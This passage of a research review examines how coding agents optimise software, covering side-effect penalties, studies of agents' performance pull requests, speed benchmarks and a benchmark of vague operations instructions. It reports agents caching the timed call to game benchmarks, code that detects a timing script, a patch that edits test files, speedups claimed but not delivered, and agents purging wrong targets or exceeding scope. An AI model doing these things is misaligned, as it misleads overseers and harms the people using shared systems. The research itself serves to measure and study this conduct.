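The first term is the reward for the task when the agent takes action a_t in state s_t. The function d measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state s′, and β sets how much this distance counts. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room walks around a vase, because the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain from a shorter route. The same agent still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs.

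The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, such an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt, which kept a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and looking ahead for delayed effects.

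The distance d also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Breaking a hundred vases is therefore penalised more than breaking one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use attainable utility instead. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise any change, up or down, in how well it could achieve them. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the one its designer meant.

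Five randomly generated goals were enough to produce this cautious behaviour in a small simulated world. But Turner and colleagues also found that if they made the penalty too heavy, the agent never reached its goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original method for offering no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, and proposes adjusting it while the agent runs.

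### Would such a penalty catch a stale cache?

None of these papers covers caches, but judging from their definitions, the penalties would probably not apply to a cache that serves stale data.

The developer can delete the cache in seconds, after which the program can do everything it could do before. If the state includes only the code and the database, a measure based only on whether each state is still reachable gives a penalty of zero. A measure that also counts the steps needed to reach each state adds a tiny penalty for the work of deleting the cache. Reorganising the database to speed up the original query would be harder to undo, so it might even be penalised more than the cache.

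Attainable utility does little better. If one of the auxiliary goals is that customers see the current price, the agent could still achieve it by removing the cache, so its ability to do so has barely changed. But customers may see old prices until someone removes the cache, which could take months.

A fuller description of the state might include what customers have seen and paid. Showing a customer an old price would then be irreversible, because she can't unsee it. But the same is true of a correct price, and a reachability measure doesn't distinguish the one that matters to the shop. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) judges side effects by how they affect later tasks in the same environment, which is closer to why people care about them. It would still overlook misled customers unless one of those tasks depended on them.

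A cruder comparison would work better, in which the developer could send the same requests to the API with and without the cache while prices change, and penalise every difference in the answers. This would catch the stale price, but it would also penalise a five-second lag that the shop might accept. Somebody would still have to decide that the answers must match but the response times need not, which comes close to stating the missing requirement.

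### Objections to the argument

Agents don't always optimise to the limit. A coding agent may add a cache, see a large improvement and stop, as some agents in speed benchmarks do. The theorems don't guarantee a loss in that case, and in the recommendation example stopping halfway would have left everyone better off, so there is good reason not to expect a cache that never refreshes. But the agent picks the TTL in one step, which can be large. A TTL of 3,600 seconds does the same damage whether the agent chose it because the number looked familiar or reached it by careful optimisation. A harness that keeps sending the agent back until it meets a speed target also makes early stopping less likely.

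Another objection is that agents have learned ordinary engineering standards and apply them without being told. This is probably true of many requirements. A capable agent doesn't need an instruction to avoid showing one customer's account page to another, and it may well know that prices need a shorter TTL than product descriptions. To that extent, Premise 2 is false. But an agent that knows from general standards that freshness matters still doesn't know how much lag this shop would accept. Uber's five-minute default, for instance, could be far too long for this shop's prices. How well agents guess such details is an empirical question.

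The last objection is that the agent can work out what people want from the current state of the world. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, describe a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the way. Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is intact, so the robot can infer that she took care not to break it. The robot learns little about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

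Their algorithm considers how Alice could have acted in the past and looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely. In simple simulated rooms, it protected the vase and a toy train. In another test, the algorithm put a battery in the train to keep the train running, although the instruction rewarded only reaching the door. The methods that penalised change failed that test because they treated moving the battery as a side effect. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to simulated physical movement, where the algorithm could reproduce a specific skill from a single state.

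A code repository contains much more evidence than a room. If the shop caches descriptions for an hour but doesn't cache prices, someone probably made that choice deliberately. A past change titled "remove price cache, customers saw old prices" would be even stronger evidence. An agent that reads the surrounding code and its history could recover some requirements the developer never thought to mention.

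But the evidence may also be missing. Shah and colleagues' robot broke a vase that stood well away from any route Alice would have taken, because the vase's survival didn't show that she had been careful. Similarly, an endpoint that reads the database on every call may not show what the original programmer wanted. They may have wanted current prices, or they may have written the shortest code that worked without thinking about caching.

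The existing code also takes 200 milliseconds to answer, and the developer has just asked the agent to change that. Some of the current behaviour has to change, and the code alone doesn't determine which parts the developer would give up. Shah and colleagues ran into the same conflict, since the preferences they inferred usually favoured leaving things as they were while the task required a change. They used a weighted sum of the two rewards, but suggested that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

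## What coding agents change when they speed up real software

Many coding agents work in public, where researchers can examine their changes. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software run more efficiently. They measured how often agents add caches, what the accompanying tests check, and whether some of the merged changes worked. They didn't count stale caches, so their figures don't show how often the fault in the price example occurs.

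### How the researchers selected the fixes

The study began with 71,677 pull requests from six agents (GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Google Jules) in repositories that more than 100 GitHub users had starred. A text filter kept the 7,660 with wording typical of performance work, such as "takes too long". Two language models then classified each one by whether its main change aimed to remove an inefficiency in the running program, and a third model settled disagreements, which left 1,613. Two researchers independently classified all of these and a third resolved their disagreements, confirming 1,262 performance fixes in 582 repositories. Most of the pull requests they rejected were new features or code cleanup that only mentioned performance.

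Qi and colleagues estimate that the text filter missed about a tenth of the real performance fixes. A bigger limitation is that the data end in October 2025, so they describe agents about a year older than today's.

A pull request contains the agent's change and its description, but usually not the developer's instruction, which may have been "make this faster" or a page of conditions. When the change breaks something, it is therefore often impossible to tell whether the agent ignored a stated requirement or missed an unstated one.

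### Caching as the usual remedy

The most common problem was repeated computation, which accounted for 27% of the fixes. In 67% of those cases, the agent used caching or memoization, storing a computed value and reusing it. Caching was the main remedy in 20% of all 1,262 fixes, twice the share of the next most common remedy, changing how the program runs tasks concurrently. Codex and Devin used caching in 26% of their fixes, and Copilot used it in 14%.

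Many of these caches probably can't go stale. If a function always gives the same output for the same input, a program can save that output forever. A price lookup is different because the price can change. The study counts both kinds of cache together, so the 20% shows how often agents use caching but not how many of their fixes could return old data.

A few of the caches do resemble the one in the price example. In cal.com, a scheduling program, Devin cached two lookups on the availability page for an hour. Unless something cleared the cache when a user changed their availability, the page could have shown the old version for up to an hour. No person commented on the change, and Devin closed it after more than a week without activity.

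In nuxtcommerce, an online shop, Codex moved the caching of product data into a new shared function. The old code cached each product's data for five minutes, and Codex kept that limit. It set a one-hour limit for robots.txt, a file of instructions for search engines, where stale data matters much less. An agent that infers requirements from the surrounding code would make choices like these, although Codex may simply have copied the five-minute limit. The owner closed the pull request after four days without saying why.

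### A cache whose test counts calls

GitButler is a version control program. Each card in its list of branches made two calls to read the user's name and email address from the computer's global settings. Copilot added a service that caches these values for 30 seconds, changing 188 lines in five files. Its test requests the user's name twice, with a stand-in for the real settings, and checks that the stand-in received only one call.

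This test confirms that a cache exists, but the name never changes between the two requests, so the test would also pass if the cache kept the name for a year. It also never renders a list of branches, so it can't show that a page with many branches makes fewer calls.

Copilot partly accounted for invalidation, since changing the name through the new service clears the saved copy. If a user changes it with a terminal command instead, the old name stays in the cache until the 30-second TTL expires. People change the name so rarely that this hardly matters, so the TTL was a reasonable choice.

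The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes for another reason, writing that "the query system has caching built in". The maintainer wanted new code to use the project's existing caching, but Copilot had built a second cache beside it. No speed or staleness test would have caught this, because the maintainer objected to where the cache was placed.

### What the tests check

Qi and colleagues had file data for 1,259 of the fixes. Agents changed at least one test in 37% of these fixes, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. In 16%, agents changed only tests of the program's behaviour, and in 10% they only adapted existing tests to the new code, for example by updating a renamed symbol. The remaining 63% changed no tests.

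Even a performance test may check very little. In the build tool rsbuild, Copilot added a test requiring a function to handle 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code already took only about 41 microseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass. Devin wrote a more useful test for cal.com after cutting the time to calculate free slots from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The test builds up to 2,000 date ranges and fails if the calculation takes more than two seconds. It would catch a return to the old code, but not a later change that lost most of the speedup.

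Changing tests made no detectable difference to whether a performance fix was merged. Of the fixes they had decided on, maintainers merged 55% of those that changed tests and 58% of those that didn't. A project's record of merging agent pull requests was a much better predictor. Projects that had merged over 90% of their earlier agent pull requests merged 84% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged at most 40% merged 33%.

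The person who ran the agent often merged its work too, as happened with 306 fixes. Of these, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges have no written comment from a person. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio display library, merged a cache written by Codex four minutes after opening the pull request. The cache was meant to keep the program from recalculating a sound's frequencies on every zoom. But the code never set the field it used to recognise audio it had already processed, so the program still recalculated them every time for decoded audio, though the cache did no harm beyond adding code.

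### Re-running 30 merged fixes

In December 2025, *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* noted that there was little evidence on whether agents' performance changes produce measurable improvements. Qi and colleagues tested this for 30 merged fixes. They built each program with and without the fix and timed the same operation at three workload sizes, running each version 12 times at each size. They counted a fix as having delivered if it cut the median time by at least 5% on the largest workload, the difference was statistically clear, and the result was consistent with any figure the agent had claimed.

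By this standard, 18 of the 30 achieved the claimed speedup. Three made the program faster, but by less than claimed. The other nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower.

Some results depended on the workload. In a Java library, an agent changed a search from checking every key in turn to repeatedly halving the range. The new search was 9% slower with the four keys in the agent's test and 4.8 times faster with 600. An instruction to make the search faster doesn't specify which number of keys matters.

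The researchers also generated tests aimed at the changed lines and ran them on both versions. The outputs differed in 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten, the difference was intended or had no consequences for callers, as with a parser that now reports an error where it used to hang. The other 14 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. Ten of those failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle. The Java search, for instance, could miss a key if the program had inserted its keys in descending order, a bug the project later fixed.

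One of the ten fixes sped up a permission check, though by less than the agent claimed. The program gives permissions to roles, and a role can inherit them from a parent role. Suppose viewers may read every article, and editors inherit this permission but also have their own rule allowing them to read articles they wrote. When an editor asks to read a colleague's article, the editor's own rule fails, but the old code goes on to check the viewer's permission and allows the request. In the new code, the failed rule hides the inherited permission, so it refuses the request.

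The same fix also changed how permission checks handle a pattern of operations, such as everything that starts with "article". The pattern can now match operations that a role only inherits, so a check that used to fail may succeed. A developer who asks for a faster permission check almost certainly wants the same results as before, but may well not write that down.

Another of the ten fixes changed a rate limiter, which stops any one client from sending too many requests. If the limit is 60 requests a minute and a client has used all 60, the limiter should refuse its next request. After the fix, it could let that request through when more than 1,024 clients were active. The new code probably keeps a limited number of client records and discards some to make room, so a blocked client whose record is discarded looks like a new one.

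Keeping fewer records saves memory, but this rate limiter stops enforcing the limit when traffic is heavy, which is when a service needs it most. A test with three clients would never reveal the problem. As with the price cache, the gain is easy to measure in an ordinary test, but the test leaves out the conditions that cause the failure.

None of the inputs that exposed these ten faults appeared in the tests that came with the fixes. The researchers could run those tests on the old code for 28 of the fixes, and in 17 cases they passed there too. Behaviour tests should pass on both versions, since a speed-up shouldn't change behaviour, but this means those tests couldn't show whether a program had the improvement. Only 2 of the 30 fixes came with tests that failed on the old code because of its performance.

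Running every changed line isn't enough either. The agents' tests ran every changed line in 10 of the 30 fixes and covered 89% of the relevant changed lines in the median fix. A test could run every line of the price cache without changing a price, so it wouldn't show whether the cache serves stale prices.

The researchers chose the 30 fixes from 216 merged fixes that changed a test, and required each to run without a network, graphics processor, user interface or database, so the sample is not random. The cache in the price example would not have qualified, because it sits in front of a database. Small, self-contained fixes may be more likely to show no measurable gain, so the nine failures could overstate how often merged fixes fail overall. The 14 unmentioned changes show that merged speed-ups can alter behaviour without anyone noticing, but they don't provide a rate for agents' work in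 general.

### A screen that stopped updating

The re-run fix that comes closest to the stale data case is from a separate test of rejected pull requests. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and the re-runs confirmed the claimed improvement in six. Four more produced a smaller improvement than the agent had claimed. This test was rougher than the one on merged fixes, with three runs per version on workloads mostly constructed by an AI agent, so the two success rates aren't comparable.

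One of the ten fixes that brought some real improvement was for vibetunnel, which shows a computer's terminal in a web browser. The fix made the program wait for a pause in the terminal's output before sending an update to the browser. When output came in bursts, as in the agent's own example, this cut the number of updates by 75%. But a steady stream of output has no pauses, so the animation on screen froze for four seconds. During that time, the user would have seen old output with no sign that it was out of date.

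An existing test caught a fault in this case, passing on the old code and failing on the new. It could do so without anyone having foreseen this particular fix, because someone had already written a test for the behaviour the fix disturbed.

### How human fixes compare

People also make mistakes when they optimise code. Qi and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Selakovic and Pradel of 98 JavaScript optimisations, 16% of which made the program slower on at least one JavaScript engine. But Qi and colleagues didn't re-run human fixes with the method they used for agents, so their results don't show whether agents change behaviour without saying so more often than people do.

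Compared with 570 human-written fixes that Zhao, Xiao and others classified in 2023, the agents' fixes changed tests more often (37% against 15%) and more often spread a single mechanism across several files (46% against 27%). The human fixes came from issue reports in 13 selected projects, so some of the difference may reflect the projects rather than whether an agent or a human wrote the fix.

A comparison within the same projects suggests that merge rates are a poor measure of code quality. In five repositories with many pull requests from both agents and humans, maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans', counting all types of work. Among pull requests that another person had approved, the merge rates were 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Much of the overall gap came from people merging their own work without approval. In one project, Devin proposed deleting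 two lines that added duplicate text to a prompt, received no approval and closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines and merged the change within 14 minutes.

In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) make a larger and more recent comparison, of 1,130 performance pull requests from agents and 1,130 from people. The two groups came from the same repositories and were matched by week, up to June 2026. The researchers counted a pull request as coming from a person if they found no visible sign of AI involvement. They used three language models to label each pull request by its optimisation technique and the evidence it offered, and kept the labels that at least two of the models gave.

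Agents and people used very similar techniques. Improvements to memory use and data reuse, the category that includes caching, made up 33.2% of the agents' changes and 33.3% of the humans'. So agents probably share the habit of caching with the programmers whose code they learned from.

Agents and people also reported validation about equally often, in 82.3% and 80.6% of cases. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), a pilot by the same group, had found that agents reported it much less often than people, at 45.7% against 63.6%, but it covered only 83 human pull requests and an earlier period. In the larger study, agents relied more on reasoning about the code and less on benchmarks, which were the main evidence in 46.1% of their validated changes and 57.2% of the humans'. But agents' use of benchmarks as the main evidence rose from 31.6% in spring 2025 to 60.1% in spring 2026,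 slightly above the human share of 58.7%.

What agents report has changed, which is a reason not to assume the 2025 data describes current agents. The change is weaker evidence about what they check. Peng and colleagues didn't run any of the code, and they point out that agents may have learned to write convincing benchmark reports without measuring any better. In both groups, only about half of the pull requests with validation gave a performance figure that the researchers' software could extract.

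The most important gap for caches is in the reporting of drawbacks. Peng and colleagues examined 130 caching and buffering changes that offered benchmark or profiling evidence. Gains in speed, throughput or data access were reported for 96 of them, but higher memory use, the best-known drawback of caching, was reported for only 17 of those 96. The share was almost the same for agents (18.2%) and people (17.1%).

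The study's nine kinds of performance measure include latency, memory, energy and build time, but none covers how stale an answer may be. If a developer had stated in a pull request that prices could now be a minute old, that would not have counted as a metric, even though it is the cache's most important drawback.

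## Speed benchmarks in which agents cached the timed call

Speed benchmarks give every agent the same written instruction, so it's easier to compare the request with the result than it is with pull requests, which seldom show what the developer asked for. GSO and SWE-fficiency build their tasks from changes that expert programmers made to speed up popular Python libraries, such as pandas for tables and NumPy for arrays. The agent gets the library as it was before the expert's change and a slow script that uses it. It has to make the script run faster by editing the library, not the script.

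### How the benchmarks score a change

Both benchmarks divide the agent's speed-up by the expert's. If the expert made the script 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 0.24.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 102 tasks in speeding up code from ten codebases. An agent solves a task if its version passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. Hidden tests use the same function in other ways, so a change that helps only the visible script should score poorly. The benchmark combines the speed-ups on different tests with a harmonic mean, which stops a huge gain on one test from masking a slowdown on another. If one test becomes 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the geometric mean is a tenfold speed-up, but the harmonic mean is a fivefold slowdown.

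*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) sets 498 tasks from nine libraries, 100 of which form the subset SWE-fficiency-Lite. Each task measures speed on a single script, which the agent sees, and checks correctness with the library's existing tests. In the median task, 7,723 of those tests cover the code the expert changed.

### Eighteen fast patches

In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps an agent optimising after it has submitted a change, for up to five submissions. For comparison, they ran a stripped-down version, which I will call loop-only, that gave the agent only the script's average running time as feedback.

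Both used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the loop-only agent matched the expert on 62 of 100 tasks. A detector labelled 18 of those 62 patches as reward hacks, although all had passed the correctness tests.

Deng and colleagues describe 17 of the patches one by one. In 14 of them, the agent added a cache that sped up the timed script because the script repeats the same work.

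The task from Dask, a library for large computations, is typical. The script repeatedly calls random_state_data_python with the same inputs, and the agent stored the first result in a global variable and returned it on later calls. In an invented example, the first call takes 100 milliseconds and each cached repeat takes 0.1. If the script makes ten calls, the average time per call falls from 100 milliseconds to about 10, a tenfold speed-up. With 1,000 calls it falls to about 0.2, a 500-fold speed-up. The first call takes 100 milliseconds either way, so the reported gain depends mostly on how many times the script repeats the call, and someone who calls the function once gains nothing.

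The function prepares random number generators, so caching its results can cause errors. Reuse is harmless if the caller supplies a fixed seed (a starting number), because the same inputs should then give the same output. But a caller who supplies no seed expects different numbers each time, and a poorly written cache would return the same ones. Deng and colleagues don't report how the agent's cache handled that case.

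In the task from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, the agent deferred work instead of caching its result. The timed script calls a method that rotates a matrix, a small grid of numbers that determines how the program turns and moves a shape. The agent changed the method to update only a stored angle, and the program now computes the matrix when another method needs it. The script never calls such a method, so the program never computes the matrix. A program that draws the shape would still have to do most of that work when it draws. Deferral could still save time if a program rotates a shape many times before drawing it once.

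Another agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beat the expert's speedup on the same task by caching. Ma and colleagues show that it stored the last rotation matrix and reused it whenever the next angle was the same. Its script ran 2.4 times faster, compared with 1.9 times for the expert's version. The expert had replaced slow array operations with arithmetic on single numbers, which speeds up rotations at any angle.

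Some of the pandas caches are more like the price cache, because the data behind them can change. One stored the result of dropna, which removes incomplete rows from a table. If a user fills in a missing value and calls dropna again, the program has to discard the stored result, or the completed row will still be absent. Deng and colleagues don't say whether any of the caches went stale like this, and as with the price cache, passing the existing tests doesn't rule it out.

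In a task from xarray, a library for labelled arrays, the agent sped up printing large arrays by formatting only the first and last rows. The shortcut applied only to very large arrays, so the existing tests didn't catch it. The remaining patch modified test files, which is hard to defend under any reading of the task.

### Timing only the first run

The full PerfAgent system differs from the loop-only agent in three ways. It times only the first run of the script, shows the agent which functions take up the time, and runs the tests that the agent's change affects. To isolate the effect of the timing, Deng and colleagues made only the timing change to the loop-only agent and ran it again. The number of hacks fell from 18 to 3.

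| Agent (all with GPT-5.1, on SWE-fficiency-Lite) | Matched the expert | Matched the expert without a judged hack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 27% | 26% |
| Codex | 39% | 39% |
| Loop-only, average of all runs | 62% | 44% |
| Loop-only, first run | 49% | 46% |
| PerfAgent | 75% | 74% |

The better measure removed most of the false gains but raised the real ones only from 44% to 46%. Each set-up ran only once, so that difference may be due to chance. The larger improvement came with the combination of the test results and the report on where the time goes. Test results alone raised the share of correct patches from 80% to 93%, but the number of patches judged to be hacks stayed at three.

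Almost none of the successful patches from OpenHands and Codex, two ordinary coding agents, were judged to be hacks. Neither agent had a controller prompting it to continue after it had finished. The agents also ran in different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the controller's effect, but the result fits the theorem on proxies, under which harm grows as an agent optimizes a flawed measure further.

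Timing only the first run suits a library function that people may call only once, but it would be a poor test for a web service. The first request always misses the cache, so even the harmless cache for product descriptions would show no speedup.

### Shortcuts and early stopping

Ma and colleagues found the same tendency to cache in a wider range of models. The agents tended to add local shortcuts, such as stored results and early exits for easy cases, where experts made the work itself more efficient. In one pandas task, the expert made the script 20.5 times faster by avoiding a slow data conversion, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet made it 2.3 times faster by adding a quick route for data with no missing values. Ma and colleagues identified these patterns by reading patches and did not report how often they occurred.

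Some shortcuts changed what the code does. One agent made a pandas operation return its input table unchanged, although the operation should apply a function to each group of rows. Another replaced a basic NumPy function for the whole program. The timed script still ran, but other code that relied on these functions would break. Across the 15 models, 9% to 45% of patches failed the existing tests.

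Agents also tended to stop early. When they fell short of the expert, they typically finished after fewer than 30 to 50 of the 100 actions allowed. Ma and colleagues call this satisficing, meaning they accept the first measurable gain and don't look for a larger one. But Ma and colleagues asked the agent only for an improvement and told it to finish once it was satisfied. They set no target and didn't reveal the expert's result, so an agent that stopped after a small gain had done what it was told.

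An agent may also stop because it can't find anything else to improve. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. PerfAgent's results suggest that both explanations are partly true. On GSO, the average speed-up rose from 2.5 times at the first submission to 6.4 times at the fifth, so there was still a lot to improve when the agent first stopped. The agent also got a fresh report on the slow functions each time, which helped it find those improvements.

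### Scores

In May 2025, every model solved fewer than 5% of the GSO tasks in a single attempt, and GPT-4o solved none. GPT-5.1 solved 19.6% in OpenHands and 39.2% in PerfAgent, not counting solutions judged to be hacks. Much of the progress since 2025 therefore came from giving the same model better feedback. These figures probably understate what agents can do now, because newer models have come out.

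On the full SWE-fficiency benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest in the 2026 paper, at 0.225 of the expert's speed-up, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.024. Claude 4.5 Opus beat the expert on 43% of the tasks. The overall score is a harmonic mean, in which a few bad results weigh heavily, so it doesn't show how an agent typically performs. If an agent equals the expert on nine tasks and fails a tenth, on which the expert achieved a 100-fold speed-up, the failed task scores 0.01 and the harmonic mean for all ten is about 0.09.

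### Cheating, or a fair reading of the request?

SWE-fficiency instructs the agent to make the script faster "AS IS", to edit only the library and to keep it functionally equivalent. A correct cache meets these requirements. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues call caching between timing runs "technically cheating" because they want to measure the script "under non-cached conditions". They left that requirement out of the instruction, much like the developer who wanted current prices but didn't say so.

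They tried to enforce it in the scoring instead, by starting a fresh process for each timing run so that nothing stored during one run could speed up the next. But a script can call the same function several times within a run, and a cache still helps there.

The argument for calling this cheating is that the cache defeats the purpose of the timing loop. Programmers repeat a measurement to average out random variation, as a capable agent very likely knows, and the cache helps only because of that repetition. PerfAgent's prompt also tells the agent not to optimise for the specific inputs in the script, and to make general improvements "for the usage scenario shown". An agent could argue that the scenario shown is somebody making the same call many times, but that is a strained reading of a script that exists to measure speed.

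The Dask cache probably counts as reward hacking under the narrow definition, in which the agent acts against an evident intent. The Matplotlib change is more debatable, because deferring work until it is needed is a standard technique and the matrix is correct whenever a program uses it. A cache that the detector labelled a hack might also be useful to someone who really does convert the same large matrix repeatedly.

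The GSO project page describes the benchmark's tests as precise specifications that define each task unambiguously. Six months after the benchmark came out, Shetty and Jain (2025) added a detector for patches that game it, because tests "don't judge intent". The detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric for telling improvements from gaming. GPT-5 judges each patch several times, and the majority decides. The detector classified about 30% of recent models' attempts as hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. The GSO leaderboard lists memoization as a "deceptive" optimisation, alongside hijacking the test harness.

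Some of these verdicts are open to doubt. The expert's patch is one solution among many, and a judge with access to it may be too suspicious of an agent that solved the problem differently. Shetty and Jain refined the detector by checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged, which helps remove false alarms but can't reveal hacks it missed. Deng and colleagues reviewed every flagged patch by hand, but still warn that such a detector may flag legitimate shortcuts or overlook subtle exploits.

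Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that language models are very good at spotting reward hacking in unambiguous cases, such as when an agent edits the test files. This is some support for using them as judges, but it is often unclear whether a cache counts as reward hacking, and a majority vote among copies of one model can't establish what the user intended if nobody wrote it down.

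SWE-fficiency has a clearer rule for code that detects when it is being timed. Some agents wrote code that checked the chain of function calls for a timing script and took a shortcut only if it found one. The benchmark rejects patches that add such checks, because a speedup should never depend on what called the code. It permits code that adapts to the size or type of its input, because human experts often write such code.

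### Stating what must not get worse

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the requirements into the instruction. The prompt requires the agent to preserve exact observable behaviour and "not improve one metric through a substantial regression in another". The 102 tasks measure running time, peak memory and average memory use over time, on several inputs per task. The agent doesn't see the performance tests, so it can't fit its changes to a particular timing loop.

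This would forbid an agent from using much more memory for a small gain in speed, a tradeoff that GSO and SWE-fficiency don't measure. It doesn't define how large a regression must be to count as substantial. Staleness isn't one of the three metrics, so only the requirement for exact behaviour covers it. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out the price cache at any TTL.

The three agents tested kept the code correct on 84% to 94% of tasks, but only 15% to 18% of their patches measurably changed the running time, compared with 93% of the experts' patches. Sarıkayak and colleagues also gave a different prompt to models that wrote a patch in one attempt, but those models couldn't explore or run the code, so the comparison can't establish whether the wording made the agents cautious.

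None of these four studies ran the same agent on the same tasks with and without a sentence about what must not get worse. The closest test involved a different instruction. Deng and colleagues told an agent how to use a profiler, the tool that finds slow functions, instead of running it for the agent. That agent matched the expert without being judged to have hacked on 16.7% of GSO tasks, compared with 39.2% for PerfAgent. PerfAgent also had the loop and the test results, so the two agents differed in several ways.

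## Operations instructions that leave out the target

In the speed benchmarks, an agent that misread the request could only spoil its own copy of a library. Agents also do operations work, such as deleting old files, restarting services and undoing releases, where a command can affect systems that other people are using. Like "make the API faster", an operations instruction may leave out how far the agent can go. It may also leave out which object to act on.

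*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with operations instructions that leave out the target. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a real tool. Each task comes in 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The files, the tools and the one action that counts as correct stay the same across all 32, so differences in the agent's behaviour should come from the wording.

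### Thirty-two wordings of one task

The wordings vary along three axes:

- Intent clarity has four levels. The first states the action in full, and later ones remove context and add hints that the system is in production, meaning that real customers use it.
- Target certainty also has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
- The extent of possible damage, which Ji and colleagues call the blast radius, has two levels. The instruction places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would reach other people and couldn't be undone.

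One task is to purge a cache's saved copies of the static files under one path. In an invented version, the most explicit instruction might be "Purge the cached copies of everything under /assets/v1/ on the development site." The vaguest might be "Production still looks wrong. Clear out the old stuff." The second instruction doesn't mention a cache, and "the old stuff" could refer to several sets of files. The correct action in both cases is to purge only /assets/v1/.

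### How the benchmark scores a run

Each agent worked in an isolated container without asking for approval of its commands. It used real tools where they were light enough to run there, and imitations of heavier services. A program then compared the state of the system before and after the run, including changed files, logged commands and effects on services. The program checked whether the agent performed the intended action, whether it touched a wrong object, and whether it did more than the task required.

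In the cache example, purging only /assets/v1/ is a safe success, and purging /assets/v2/ instead is a wrong-target error. Purging the entire cache is over-scope. It removes the old files, as the person wanted, but it also removes everything else, so pages load slowly until the cache refills. A test that checked only whether the old files were gone would count this as a success.

A run is a safe success only if the agent performs the intended action without acting on a wrong target or exceeding the permitted scope. Ji and colleagues call a run with either violation an overstep. Many oversteps involve both violations, partly because the definitions overlap. For instance, an object that belongs to a different owner can count both as a wrong target and as outside the permitted scope.

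Since the checks are handwritten rules, anyone can repeat the scoring and get the same result. But only one action per task counts as correct, so a sensible alternative may be scored as a failure.

### Vague targets and vague intent

These figures cover only the runs in which the agent acted. Each row compares the clearest or safest wording with the vaguest or most dangerous one.

| What the wording changed | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
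|---|---|---|---|
| Target: named to vaguest | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Intent: explicit to vaguest | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Possible damage: contained to shared | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

Vague targets did by far the most harm. Agents could often work out a poorly described action if they knew which object it concerned, because few actions make sense for a crashed process or an expired file. In the logs, agents that weren't given a target picked a plausible object from what they found nearby and acted on it without checking.

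The test's design partly explains the fall to 8.6%. If "the old one" fits five objects and only one counts as correct, an agent that picks at random will be right a fifth of the time, however capable it is. It is more telling that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest target, compared with 70.9% of runs with a named one.

Even when the instruction named the target, the agents overstepped in about a third of the runs in which they acted. That figure averages over all levels of intent, so it includes instructions that named the target but were vague about what to do with it.

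### Possible damage

The agents were almost as likely to act on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), though a careful person would hesitate more before running a command that could affect every customer. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% on contained systems to 1.0% on shared ones.

Ji and colleagues conclude that agents react to what an instruction leaves out rather than to how much damage the command could do, but the design allows other explanations. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files and services whether the instruction described the system as contained or shared. The vaguer levels of intent also included hints about production. Agents acted less often at those levels (58.5% of runs at the vaguest, against 72.3% at the clearest), and caution about damage could explain some of that drop.

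The pooled figures also give more weight to DeepSeek-v4, which had more scored runs than the others and acted most often. If the five set-ups counted equally, the rates of action would be about 58% and 56%, which are lower than the pooled rates but still close together.

### Oversteps across the five set-ups

Among runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% violated at least one boundary. Across all runs, the rate was 27.0% to 46.3%. The first range indicates how risky the agent's actions are, and the second how often a vague request leads to an overstep. The paper's abstract gives the first range as a share of runs, without limiting it to those in which the agent acted.

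The study tested three models in three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, when it acted | Asked |
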